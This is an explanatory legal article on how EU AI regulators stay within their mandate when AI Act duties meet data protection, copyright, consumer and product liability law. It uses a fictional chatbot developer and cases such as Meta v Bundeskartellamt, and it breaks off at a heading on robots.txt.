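# How AI regulators stay within their mandate when safety rules touch other areas of law

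## The regulators, the laws and the powers involved

AI regulation consists of the legal duties of those who develop, sell or use artificial intelligence, and the public bodies that enforce those duties. In the European Union, the main law is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026. Companies that build AI must also obey laws on personal data, copyright, consumer protection and defective products, which other authorities or the courts enforce. Some duties in the AI Act cannot be understood without these other laws, so an AI regulator regularly has to ask how far its own powers reach.

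### A developer and its chatbot

Aldwin is a fictional company with its head office in Dublin. It copies several billion web pages and trains a large language model on them. It sells the public across the EU a chatbot that runs on the model and can write text and make images, and it stores users' chats to detect misuse. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks and be built into many products, has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Aldwin's model took more than that, so it counts as a model with systemic risk, which brings extra duties, unless Aldwin can show otherwise.

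Copyright law applies from the first download, because most web pages contain protected works. Directive (EU) 2019/790 permits copying for text and data mining (automated analysis of large amounts of material) unless the copyright holder has stated that the work may not be copied for that purpose, which is called a rights reservation. The pages also contain names, photographs and forum posts, so Aldwin needs a legal basis for processing them under the GDPR, the EU's general law on personal data. The AI Act does not cover research and development that takes place before a model reaches the market (Article 2(8)). Once Aldwin puts the model on sale, it becomes a provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a model or system and places it on the market. Article 53(1)(c) then requires it to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rights reservations (consolidated text in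 Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). So a photographer could sue Aldwin over the scraping, a data protection authority could investigate it, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, could ask to see the policy.

The AI Act gives a reason to keep the stored chats, and the GDPR limits how they are kept. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks and to track serious incidents. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned systems that lack adequate safeguards and foreseeably produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) in the European Union's Digital Omnibus lists abuse detection among the possible safeguards and adds that providers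 may follow up misuse "in full compliance with Union privacy and data protection law". Data protection authorities still decide how long Aldwin may keep a conversation and who may read it.

The most laws apply to selling the chatbot. Article 50 of the AI Act requires Aldwin to design it so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Consumer law governs the advertising and the contract, and product liability law determines who pays if a defect in the chatbot injures someone.

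### What a mandate is

A public body's mandate, or competence, is the set of tasks and powers that a law gives it, and it may not act outside them. A body can exceed its mandate by taking up a subject that belongs to someone else, or by using a power the law has not given it on a subject that is its own.

The EU treaties contain this limit. Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union sets out the principle of conferral, under which the Union may act only within the competences that the member states have given it. Article 13 applies the same rule to each institution, and therefore to the Commission and its AI Office. Member states keep every power they have not handed over, but their authorities still need a basis in national or EU law for what they do to a company.

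In Aldwin's case, this principle means the AI Office may examine the copyright policy, because Articles 53 and 88 of the AI Act make that its job, but may not award damages to the photographer, because no article gives it that power. Where the amended Act attaches conditions to one of the AI Office's powers over AI systems, recital 33 of the Digital Omnibus also forbids the office to avoid those conditions by using a related general power instead.

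American law is much the same. A federal agency has only the power that Congress gives it by statute, as the Supreme Court said in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts also decide for themselves what these statutes mean instead of deferring to the agency's reasonable reading. If Aldwin sold its chatbot in the United States, the Federal Trade Commission could act against deceptive claims about it, because the FTC Act covers unfair and deceptive practices. The Commission would need authority from another statute to make rules on other subjects.

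### Who decides what

Five kinds of body recur in Aldwin's case.

- **The AI Office** decides whether providers of general-purpose AI models meet their duties under the AI Act, and whether certain AI systems that run on their own models comply. In law it is the Commission: Article 3(47) treats every reference to the one as a reference to the other. Since August 2026, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported, it has had powers to inspect, restrict and fine.
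- **Market surveillance authorities** are national bodies that check whether products follow EU rules. Under the AI Act they decide whether the remaining AI systems comply, and can order a company to correct or withdraw one.
- **Data protection authorities** are independent national bodies that decide whether a company's use of personal data is lawful. As Aldwin has its head office in Dublin, the Irish authority leads on its cross-border cases.
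- **The European Data Protection Board (EDPB)** brings the data protection authorities together. It issues common readings of the GDPR and, when the authorities cannot agree on a cross-border case, decides the dispute with binding effect on them.
- **The courts** decide claims between private parties and review what the authorities do. National courts handle the claims and the national authorities; the Court of Justice of the European Union reviews the Commission's decisions and gives the final interpretation of EU law.

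Whether the AI Office or a national authority supervises an AI system depends on who developed the system and the model it runs on. Aldwin developed both the model and the chatbot, so the AI Office supervises both. If a travel agency in Lisbon built its own assistant on Aldwin's model, the Portuguese market surveillance authority would supervise the assistant and the AI Office would still supervise the model. If Aldwin put its chatbot into a talking toy, national authorities would supervise that system, because Article 75 exempts AI systems related to products under listed EU safety laws from the AI Office's supervision. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that this division is harder to apply to AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps with little human oversight.

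The other laws have enforcers of their own, and two of them have no regulator in the ordinary sense.

Data protection law protects people against unlawful use of information about them and gives them rights, such as the right to access that information or have it erased. Data protection authorities enforce the law, and individuals can also go to court.

Copyright protects authors and other rights holders against unauthorised copying and distribution of their works. They enforce it themselves by suing in national courts. No EU authority decides whether a company has infringed copyright.

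Consumer law protects buyers against misleading or aggressive selling and unfair contract terms. National consumer authorities enforce it in most member states, and consumer organisations can bring cases in court.

Product liability law lets people harmed by defective products claim compensation in national courts. The new Directive (EU) 2024/2853 expressly treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

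The AI Act leaves much of this other law unchanged through savings clauses, provisions stating that one law does not affect another. Article 2(7) preserves the GDPR, with two exceptions, and Article 2(9) preserves EU rules on consumer protection and product safety. Article 2 has no such clause for copyright, which the Act addresses through the provider's duty to have a copyright compliance policy.

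### Which instruments bind, and whom

The texts that regulators publish vary in legal force. The list below orders them from strongest to weakest. The EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights rank above all of them.

| Instrument | Example | Whom it binds | Who has the last word on its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The AI Act and the GDPR (regulations); the copyright directive | A regulation binds companies and authorities directly; a directive binds member states, which put it into national law | The Court of Justice |
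| Delegated or implementing act | A change to the 10^25 threshold | Everyone within its scope, as long as the Commission stays within the power the statute gives it | The Court of Justice, which can also annul it |
| Guidelines | The Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices | Neither companies nor courts; to a degree, the body that issued them | The courts, whatever the guidelines contain |
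| Code of practice | The code of July 2025 for general-purpose AI models | No one by force of law; signatories commit themselves | The AI Office assesses compliance with the Act; the Court of Justice interprets the Act |

Delegated acts supplement or amend the non-essential parts of a statute, and Parliament or the Council can block one by objecting within three months. Implementing acts set uniform conditions for applying a statute. Either kind can change where one law stops and another applies. For example, the Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that specify where certain AI Act duties may give way to product safety law that already protects people equally well.

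Guidelines matter more than the table suggests, because the Court of Justice has, in competition cases, held the Commission to its own published guidelines unless it gives reasons for departing from them. Aldwin can therefore rely on them to some extent against the AI Office, but not against the photographer. A national court that is unsure what EU law means can ask the Court of Justice, and a court of last instance normally must. The AI Office cannot, so if it is unsure about a point of copyright law, it has to form a view and wait for a challenge.

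The code of practice has the least legal force. Providers may use it to demonstrate compliance, and those that do not adhere to it must show other adequate means. According to its text, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve the code by implementing act and give it general validity, on the ground that codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity (a legal assumption that whoever follows the text has met the duty). European harmonised standards do create one. Article 53(4) still contains the words "approved code of practice" after the amendment, although recital 41 of the Omnibus refers to codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The code's copyright chapter is the part that comes closest to another body of law.

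### Four ways in which two laws meet

Two laws overlap when both apply to the same conduct and a company can obey both. Suppose Aldwin's chatbot introduces itself as "Emma from customer care". That may breach Article 50 of the AI Act and also mislead consumers under consumer law. Saying at the start of the chat that Emma is an AI would do much to satisfy both laws, but until Aldwin does so, two authorities may each open a case. Sometimes the legislature removes an overlap. In 2026 it took AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act and told the Commission to write matching requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

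Laws conflict when a company cannot obey one without breaking the other. This happens less often than companies fear. Suppose the AI Office is investigating the chatbot and orders Aldwin to retain the relevant chats, while a user in Berlin asks Aldwin to erase hers under the GDPR. Aldwin can keep the chats because the GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation. The AI Act could not have overridden that right, because its Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR unaffected except for bias testing with sensitive data and certain supervised trials, and a retention order is neither. A harder case would arise if the Irish authority found that Aldwin never had a legal basis for storing the chats and ordered their deletion while the AI Office still wanted them as evidence. Article 2(7) favours the Irish authority, but the AI Act has no rule on what then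 happens to the evidence, so the two bodies would have to settle that between them.

**Gap.** Sometimes no law reaches the conduct, or none gives the injured person the remedy they need. For example, a user follows the chatbot's tax advice and loses €20,000. Fines under the AI Act go to the public purse. The product liability directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a purely financial loss. Consumer law may help if Aldwin's advertising was misleading, and national contract law may help too. If neither does, the user bears the loss, because the AI Office cannot order Aldwin to pay.

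It is the legislature's job to fill gaps in the law, and the AI Act is an example. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview justifies the Act on the ground that existing legislation gave some protection but not enough, for instance to a job applicant who cannot find out why an AI system rejected them. Parliament and the Council likewise judged an explicit ban on "nudification" tools necessary and added it to Article 5 in 2026.

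**Reference.** One law can also make another law part of its own test. The ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material takes its definition from Directive 2011/93/EU. Article 4a, on the use of sensitive data to find bias, depends partly on what counts as discrimination under EU law. Article 53(1)(c) refers to the rights reservation in the copyright directive. An authority applying such a provision has to read the other statute too, which it wouldn't need to do if the laws merely overlapped. To judge whether Aldwin's policy identifies and respects rights reservations, the AI Office needs a view on what makes a reservation valid, such as whether a sentence in a website's terms of use is enough or only a machine-readable signal will do. The AI Office has no power to settle that question of copyright law for the photographer or for the court that hears her claim.

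## When a regulator may apply a law it does not enforce

The AI Office has to read the copyright directive to judge Aldwin's copyright policy. Hardly anyone disputes that it may do so, and the disputes are about what it does next. Lawyers use "applying" another law to mean at least four different acts, and whether a regulator has exceeded its mandate depends on which of them it has performed.

### Mentioning, finding, enforcing and interpreting

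Suppose Aldwin's crawler copied photographs from a website whose code contained a machine-readable rights reservation, and the photographer has sued Aldwin in Hamburg.

If the AI Office notes in a decision that a copyright lawsuit exists, or explains what the copyright directive provides, it only mentions copyright law and doesn't change anyone's legal position. The office needs no special power for this, because any body that must give reasons for its decisions may describe the legal background.

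In an incidental finding, the regulator goes further and concludes that a company has breached another law, because it needs that conclusion to decide a case under its own. The AI Office, for example, may have to decide whether the signal on the photographer's site was a valid reservation before it can decide whether Aldwin's copyright policy failed. That conclusion belongs in the reasons for the decision. The operative part, which has legal effect, would state only that Aldwin breached the AI Act. The photographer could show the decision to the judge in Hamburg, but the judge would still have to decide her claim independently.

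Enforcing a law means using the powers that law creates. Article 58 of the GDPR lets data protection authorities investigate, order corrections and bring breaches before a court, and copyright law lets a judge award damages. The AI Office can fine Aldwin under the AI Act for a defective policy, but it has none of the powers created by the GDPR or copyright law, even if it is sure that Aldwin broke those laws.

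An authoritative interpretation fixes the meaning of a law for others. The Court of Justice does this for all EU law, and the EDPB does it for data protection authorities when it settles a dispute between them. Every incidental finding also interprets the law, but only for a single case, and the next court may reject that interpretation.

Most arguments about mandate are about where an incidental finding becomes enforcement, because a measure under one law can have the effect of a measure under another. If the AI Office made Aldwin exclude every site with such a signal from its next training run, it would be acting under the AI Act, but the photographer would get much of what an injunction would give her.

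### What the statute can settle in advance

A legislature that expects two laws to meet can write a rule for it. The AI Act does so in several ways.

The AI Act has savings clauses, which leave other laws unchanged, for data protection, consumer protection and product safety. Article 2(5) does the same for the rules in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, about when an intermediary is liable for what its users post. If Aldwin hosts a gallery of images that users made with the chatbot, it has the same protection from liability for those images as it would without the AI Act. Article 2(7) covers the GDPR and three related laws, and adds that EU law on personal data, privacy and confidential communications applies to personal data that companies process in connection with the AI Act.

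Other provisions make another law part of the AI Act's own duties. Article 53(1)(c) does this by citing the copyright directive, and the 2026 ban on sexual images of real people does it without a citation. The ban lets a system make such images only with consent that is "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". The GDPR defines consent in nearly the same words and requires explicit consent for sensitive data. If Aldwin offered a feature that turns adults' own photographs into realistic nude portraits, the regulator would have to decide whether ticking a box during sign-up meets that standard. Under Recital 12 of the European Union's Digital Omnibus, the provider is expected to collect consent in compliance with the GDPR, so it would be strange to give the word a different meaning here. The related ban on child sexual abuse material has an exception that depends on national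 law, for example where the police lawfully generate such material to investigate a crime, so anyone applying it needs to know the criminal law of the country concerned.

A legislature that tells a regulator to check whether a company respects rights reservations implicitly permits the regulator to form a view on what a reservation is, because it must expect the regulator to need one.

Under an equivalence rule, complying with one law is enough to satisfy requirements in another. The Omnibus added two such rules to the AI Act. One of them, Article 42(3), which recital 19 explains, covers cybersecurity. Suppose Aldwin sells employers an installable program that ranks job applicants, a use that will be subject to the AI Act's high-risk rules from December 2027. The program would probably also fall under Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for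 products with digital elements. If Aldwin meets those requirements, and its EU declaration of conformity (the manufacturer's formal statement that a product complies) covers the points in Article 15 of the AI Act, the program counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The rule does not extend to Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements.

Article 2(13), the subject of recital 5, removes duties rather than treating them as met. It is the basis for the delegated acts on AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The Commission must specify the systems, the requirements that will not apply and the conditions, and it may not lower the overall level of protection. On the natural reading, a manufacturer cannot argue before a national authority that its own product deserves the same treatment.

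The shortcut in Article 42(3) applies only if the program meets the Cyber Resilience Act, so an authority that doubts Aldwin's declaration has to examine that incidental question about another law. Under Article 2(13), once the delegated act exists, the authority mostly has to check whether the product fits the Commission's description.

No rule of either type connects the AI Act to the GDPR, copyright or consumer law. The closest provision is the amended Article 27(4), which lets a deployer (whoever uses an AI system professionally) reuse parts of a data protection impact assessment in the fundamental rights assessment that the AI Act requires. This saves paperwork, but the deployer must still comply with both laws.

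### What a savings clause settles

Both the AI Act and the GDPR apply to Aldwin's storage of chats. Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, Aldwin's safety duties do not suspend the GDPR, so Aldwin cannot cite those duties to the Irish data protection authority as a reason the GDPR does not apply. If the AI Act can be read in two ways and only one lets Aldwin obey both laws, the regulator should choose that reading.

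The clause does not settle who may say that Aldwin has broken the GDPR, because it preserves that law without reserving its application to one authority. The EU legislature can also expressly protect an authority's role. Recital 36 of the Omnibus, on fundamental rights bodies' access to AI documentation, is "without prejudice to the competences, tasks, powers and independence" of those bodies. Recital 10 of the original AI Act likewise leaves intact the tasks and powers of data protection authorities.

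Even this wording does not clearly forbid an incidental finding. If the AI Office wrote that Aldwin had no legal basis for keeping chats for five years, the Irish authority would keep all its powers and could still open its own case and reach the opposite conclusion. If it did, Aldwin would have two public bodies telling it different things about one law, and it could fairly say that this affects the GDPR in practice. Article 2(7) does not resolve that problem, but the Court of Justice has dealt with a similar one in competition law, where the statutes did not address it either.

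### Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt

The case is *Meta Platforms Inc. v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), which the Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 4 July 2023. Facebook charged its users nothing and earned its money from personalised advertising. To sign up, people had to accept terms under which the company also collected data about them from Instagram, WhatsApp, and outside websites and apps that had built in Facebook's tools, such as the "Like" button. It linked this data to their Facebook accounts.

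The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, found that Facebook dominated the German market for private social networks. *Meta v Bundeskartellamt: Something Old, Something New* (Van de Waerdt, 2023) puts Facebook's share of daily active users at over 95 per cent. In February 2019 the authority decided that Facebook's terms were an abuse of its dominant position under German competition law, because the company had no valid legal basis under the GDPR for combining the data. It prohibited Facebook from requiring users to accept this processing in order to use the network, and ordered it to change its terms. It did not impose a fine (Ribera Martínez, 2023, *The Court of Justice Kicks Around the Dichotomy Between Data Protection and Competition Law*).

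Meta challenged the decision before the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf, which referred questions to the Court of Justice. The Düsseldorf court asked whether the GDPR allows a competition authority to find that a company's terms breach the GDPR and to order an end to that breach. It also asked whether the duty of sincere cooperation allows this while the lead data protection authority is investigating the same terms. If the answer was no, it asked whether the competition authority could at least form a view on GDPR compliance when weighing interests under its own law.

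The Court of Justice took both versions together and answered a question about a finding "of an incidental nature" in a competition case. This limits the ruling, since the Court never approved an order whose purpose is to end a breach of the GDPR.

The Court began with the GDPR's text. The rules on cooperation apply to data protection authorities, and no provision stops a competition authority from finding, in the course of its own work, that a dominant company's data processing breaks the GDPR. The Court then noted that competition authorities have to consider all the circumstances to judge whether a dominant company has departed from normal competition, and that compliance with the GDPR can be a "vital clue". Access to personal data has become an important part of competition between digital companies, so excluding data protection rules from the analysis would weaken competition law.

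The Court also explained why the Bundeskartellamt had not taken over the role of the data protection authorities. An authority that notes a breach of the GDPR only to establish an abuse, and bases its remedy on competition law, performs none of the tasks that the GDPR gives to data protection authorities and uses none of their powers. The distinction therefore depends on the purpose of the finding and the legal basis of the remedy rather than on the remedy's practical effect, which in this case was very close to what a data protection authority might have ordered.

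The permission has conditions.

The finding must be necessary to establish the abuse. The Court did not say how strictly to read "necessary". A "vital clue" may be one piece of evidence among several, whereas "necessary" suggests that the case fails without it. Meta withdrew its appeal in 2024, so the Düsseldorf court never had to decide between these readings.

The competition authority must find out whether a competent data protection authority or the Court of Justice has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it may not depart from that ruling on the GDPR, but it is free to draw its own conclusions under competition law.

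The competition authority must consult the data protection authorities and seek their cooperation if it is unsure how far an earlier decision reaches, if they are examining the same or similar conduct, or if no one is investigating and it believes that the company is breaking the GDPR. It must therefore consult them in almost every case where no clear decision exists. The consultation should remove the doubt or establish whether the competition authority has to wait.

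A data protection authority consulted by a competition authority must reply within a reasonable time, which the Court did not define in days. It must provide information that helps clear up the competition authority's doubt or, where appropriate, say whether it intends to start the GDPR's procedure for reaching a joint decision. If it does not reply in time, or has no objection, the competition authority may continue its investigation.

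The Bundeskartellamt appeared to have met its duty to cooperate. In October and November 2018 it contacted the federal data protection commissioner, the Hamburg commissioner and the Irish authority. They confirmed that they were not investigating similar facts and did not object.

Only the Court can interpret the GDPR in a way that binds both competition authorities and data protection authorities, and it did so in the same judgment. According to the text in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), the Court held that a dominant company's users can in principle give valid consent, but that dominance is an important factor in deciding whether they gave it freely.

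### Objections to the judgment

Some German lawyers had opposed the Bundeskartellamt's approach from the start. Taylor Wessing's *ECJ decision in the Facebook case* (2023) reports their complaint that competition law is not a general instrument for solving data protection problems. Van de Waerdt reasonably replies that an authority still has to prove a breach of its own law, and most GDPR breaches will not be enough to do that. A company that combines data on a huge scale without any legal basis gains an advantage that law-abiding rivals cannot have, but a badly worded privacy notice probably gives a company no such advantage.

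Ribera Martínez's criticism is harder to answer. She argues that the distinction between applying the GDPR "incidentally" and applying it "directly" is artificial, because the GDPR made up most of the Bundeskartellamt's reasoning and the decision would fail without it. Her description is fair, and it reveals a tension in the test. The authority should have applied the GDPR only if it could not win without it, but the more necessary a GDPR finding is to a decision, the less incidental it looks.

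The test makes sense only if "incidental" describes the finding's legal status, not its weight. The finding can decide the case and still be incidental, provided it appears only in the reasons for the decision and the authority uses only its own powers. The rule is coherent, but it protects companies less than the word "incidental" suggests.

The commentators also disagree about what happens if the data protection authority objects. Van de Waerdt infers that the competition authority then cannot base its case on a breach of the GDPR, since the Court allowed it to continue only where there was no objection or no reply. Ribera Martínez stresses that the data protection authority's views in a consultation do not bind the competition authority in substance. The judgment partly supports both readings. An objection seems able to delay the investigation, but only a decision binds the competition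 authority on the GDPR. The Court did not say how long an objection can block a case if no decision follows.

Brook and Eben (2023), in *Another Missed Opportunity*, think the Court handled the relationship between the authorities better than that between the laws. It gave the data protection authority the final say between the two enforcers on the GDPR, but left open how much a breach should count towards finding an abuse. They also point out that the Bundeskartellamt had relied only on German law, whereas the Court answered as if the case concerned Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU's own ban on abuse of dominance. That makes it harder to tell which features of competition law the ruling depends on, which one would need to know to apply it elsewhere. Ribera Martínez considers the case too unusual to be a blueprint for enforcement.

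### Does the test reach AI regulators?

No court is known to have applied the *Meta* test to the AI Office or to a market surveillance authority. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, and the Court's ruling in *Meta* concerned national competition authorities.

Several parts of the reasoning would carry over easily. The GDPR does not address market surveillance authorities, just as it does not address competition authorities. The duty of sincere cooperation binds every national authority that applies EU law. The Court referred to "rules other than those relating to competition law" and gave data protection only as an example. Van de Waerdt concludes from this that the approach could extend to breaches of environmental law. He also argues that the European Commission could use it in competition cases. The Commission could consult the EDPB, where it has a non-voting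 seat and from which it can request an opinion. This argument would also help the AI Office, which is legally the Commission.

Where the AI Act refers to rights reservations or borrows the GDPR's idea of consent, the legislature has already made the other law relevant. Competition law had no such link, so the Bundeskartellamt had to show that the GDPR was relevant to a broad ban on abuse.

There are serious reasons for doubt, however. A ban on abusing a dominant position is open-ended, and the Court relied on the need to consider all the circumstances. Most duties in the AI Act are more specific. The AI Office can decide whether Aldwin told users that they were talking to a machine without looking at the GDPR. The argument that data is a parameter of competition also has no obvious equivalent under the AI Act.

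The Court also gave weight to the different aims of the two laws. Competition authorities protect competition while data protection authorities protect fundamental rights, so one does not replace the other. The AI Act, however, is meant to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety. An AI regulator that finds a GDPR breach in order to protect people's rights is therefore much closer to doing the data protection authority's own work.

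The Court also noted that no EU law contained specific rules on cooperation between the two types of authority. Article 77 of the AI Act does contain such rules. It gives bodies that protect fundamental rights access to AI documentation and, since the 2026 amendment, requires them and the market surveillance authorities to cooperate. A judge could conclude that the legislature has already chosen the form of cooperation, which leaves a smaller gap for the treaty duty to fill. But Article 77 does not specify whose reading of the GDPR prevails, so that part of the gap remains.

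The rule in *Meta*, which required a national authority to accept the decisions of other national authorities, is harder to apply to the AI Office. If it applied, the Commission would have to accept the Irish authority's reading of the GDPR, even though the Commission can take Ireland to court for misapplying that law. If it did not apply, Aldwin would be worse off, because it could receive incompatible instructions from the Irish authority and the Commission. An opinion from the EDPB would be the most sensible solution, and joint guidelines could prevent some of these conflicts.

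On balance, the arguments against narrow the test more than they exclude it. An AI regulator could probably make an incidental finding where its own statute makes the other law part of the duty, and would rarely have good grounds for one elsewhere. Aldwin's case shows the range:

- **The portrait feature.** The ban in Article 5 depends on consent, so the AI Office has to decide whether users gave it. If the Irish authority has already ruled that the tick box does not produce valid consent, the office should accept that. It may then decide for itself whether Aldwin's safeguards were adequate under the AI Act.
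- **The stored chats.** The AI Office can judge whether Aldwin does enough to detect misuse without ruling on whether it keeps chats for too long under the GDPR. A finding on that point would fail the necessity condition. The office may mention its concern and tell the Irish authority.
- **The copyright policy.** The AI Office needs a view on the rights reservation, but there is no copyright authority for it to consult. It can follow the Court of Justice where the Court has ruled and take account of national judgments. Beyond that, the part of the *Meta* test that disciplines the regulator most has nothing to work on.

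The question hardly arises when one body holds both mandates. The European Data Protection Supervisor, for example, oversees both personal data and AI systems in the EU's own institutions.

### How American courts treat the same problem

American courts ask mainly how much weight an agency's reading of someone else's statute deserves. The Supreme Court's answer, well before 2024, was none.

In *Hoffman Plastic Compounds v. NLRB* (2002), a company had laid off José Castro for supporting a union. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the federal law on union rights, awarded him about $67,000 in back pay. Castro had used another person's birth certificate to get the job and had no right to work in the United States. The Supreme Court set the award aside by five votes to four. The Board has wide discretion over remedies under its own statute, but this one conflicted with federal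 immigration policy, which the Board has no authority to administer. Nobody disputed Castro's immigration status, so the Board's error was in its choice of remedy.

*Epic Systems Corp. v. Lewis* (2018) concerned the meaning of a statute. Employees who had signed contracts requiring them to arbitrate disputes individually tried to sue collectively. The Board believed that such contracts violated the labour statute. The Supreme Court disagreed, again by five to four, in an opinion by Justice Gorsuch (FindLaw, 2018). According to *Federal Common Law versus Agency Power* (Deacon, 2019), the Court relied on the Federal Arbitration Act's guarantee that agreements to arbitrate are valid and enforceable.

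The employees had asked the Court to defer to the Board's reading under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), which told courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. According to Justia's *Epic Systems Corp. v. Lewis* (2018), the Court refused because the Board does not administer the Arbitration Act. National Law Review's *Supreme Court's Decision in Epic Systems* describes a separate ground in the opinion, that the ordinary rules of interpretation already gave an answer and so left no ambiguity for an agency to resolve.

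Courts used to give much more deference to an agency's reading of its own statute than to its reading of another agency's. Most of that difference disappeared in 2024, when *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*, but some remains. Courts may still respect an agency's view in proportion to its expertise and the quality of its reasoning, and an agency has the least expertise in statutes it does not work with. Congress can also expressly give an agency discretion, usually in the agency's own statute. The limit on remedies in *Hoffman Plastic* never depended on *Chevron* and still stands.

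Suppose Aldwin advertised in the United States that its model "never infringes copyright", and the Federal Trade Commission sued it for deception. The Commission would need a view on copyright law to show that the claim was false. No general rule would require it to consult the Copyright Office or wait for another agency first, but the court would decide the copyright question for itself, without deferring to the Commission. Aldwin's defence would be that the Commission had got copyright law wrong. In Europe, if the *Meta* test does apply to AI regulators, Aldwin could challenge a finding under the GDPR without disputing its content, by arguing that the regulator did not need the finding or had failed to consult.

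## Copyright and the EU code of practice for AI models

The AI Office has no copyright authority to consult, so it judges Aldwin's copyright policy mainly by the copyright chapter of the code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The chapter is a few pages long, and companies that sign it commit to five measures. Parts of it repeat what copyright law already requires, but it also includes positions on rights reservations and chatbot answers that the Court of Justice has not yet confirmed.

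### How copyright got into an AI safety law

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no copyright duty for AI developers. It sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses, and a model with no particular use fitted that scheme badly. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, authors and publishers objected that developers had trained such models on their work. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to make developers publish a summary of their copyrighted training material. In the final negotiations the legislators widened the summary to cover all training content (now Article 53(1)(d)) and added the requirement for a copyright policy (Article 53(1)(c)).

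The summary helps rightsholders find out whether a developer has used their work. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), it must name Aldwin's crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically), give the period in which they ran, and list the top 10 per cent of the domains they scraped. The photographer who is suing Aldwin can look for her website there, though a small site may well not be listed. The policy governs what Aldwin's crawler does when it encounters her reservation.

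Both duties apply only to providers of general-purpose models. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* notes that they do not directly apply to organisations that compile datasets, such as the German non-profit LAION, or, as a rule, to companies that build systems on someone else's model.

Under Recital 106 of the Act, Aldwin needs the policy wherever it copied the works, so that no provider gains an advantage in the EU by following lower copyright standards elsewhere. Copyright law is territorial. If Aldwin's servers copied the photographs in Oregon, American law governs that copying, and a German court would normally find no infringement of German copyright. Aldwin's policy would still have to provide for her reservation of rights.

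*Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) examines whether the Act improperly extends EU copyright rules to training abroad. The best defence is that the copyright duty is a condition of selling a model in the EU. EU law can also bar a cosmetic from sale because its maker tested it on animals abroad, and few people regard that as regulating foreign laboratories. But the copyright duty is an odd condition of sale, because it depends on rightholders reserving their rights under Article 4(3) of the copyright directive, and where the directive doesn't apply there is strictly nothing to reserve. A recital can explain an article but can't add a duty to it, and Article 53(1)(c) doesn't mention training abroad. A provider that trained its model outside the EU could reasonably argue this in court.

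Under Recital 108, the AI Office should monitor whether a provider has met its duties without making a "work-by-work assessment of the training data" for copyright compliance. On a sensible reading, the office may use the photographer's website to test how Aldwin's crawler treats a certain kind of signal, but it may not go through the dataset to establish which photographs Aldwin copied unlawfully. That would require it to decide who owns each picture, whether the picture is original enough for protection and whether anyone had granted a licence, which are questions a judge answers in an infringement case.

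### The five measures

A working group led by the law professors Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard drafted the copyright chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its recitals leave the interpretation of copyright law to national courts and ultimately the Court of Justice, and state that adherence to the code "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright". Under the chapter's commitment, signatories are responsible for checking that the five measures satisfy the copyright law of each member state where they copy anything.

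Under Measure 1.1, signatories commit to putting their copyright policy in a single document, keeping it up to date and making particular people responsible for it. Copyright law has never required companies to write down how they intend to comply. This new duty comes from Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act, and the measure only specifies its form. Publishing a summary is optional.

Measure 1.2 concerns lawful access. The directive's exception for text and data mining covers only works that the person mining them can lawfully access. Signatories therefore commit not to circumvent paywalls or other effective technical barriers. This restates existing law, since member states must already prohibit such circumvention. Signatories also commit not to crawl websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers.

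That second commitment is probably narrower than the law. In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General (an independent adviser to the Court of Justice), gave his opinion on lawful access in *Like Company v Google*. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), he considers obviously illegal sources off limits for training, including pirate sites and shadow libraries (unauthorised online collections of books and papers). He did not limit this to sites on an official list. A signatory could therefore comply with the measure while scraping a shadow library that no European court has yet dealt with, but a judge may well not consider that lawful access. The narrower test still suits a regulator with no mandate over copyright, because the AI Office never has to decide which websites infringe and can wait for a body with the power to do so.

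Measure 1.3 commits signatories to comply with rights reservations, but only those made in certain ways. Measure 1.4 adds a duty to prevent infringing outputs.

Measure 1.5 gives rightsholders an electronic contact point and a way to complain. Copyright law lets them go to court, so the complaint process is also an addition to it. Signatories must handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is manifestly unfounded or repeats one they have already answered. Each company judges the complaints about itself and nobody reviews its answers, so a single photographer may not get far. But if two hundred photographers complained about the same crawler, the AI Office would have good reason to doubt the company's copyright policy without examining any of the photographs.

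### Honouring robots.txt

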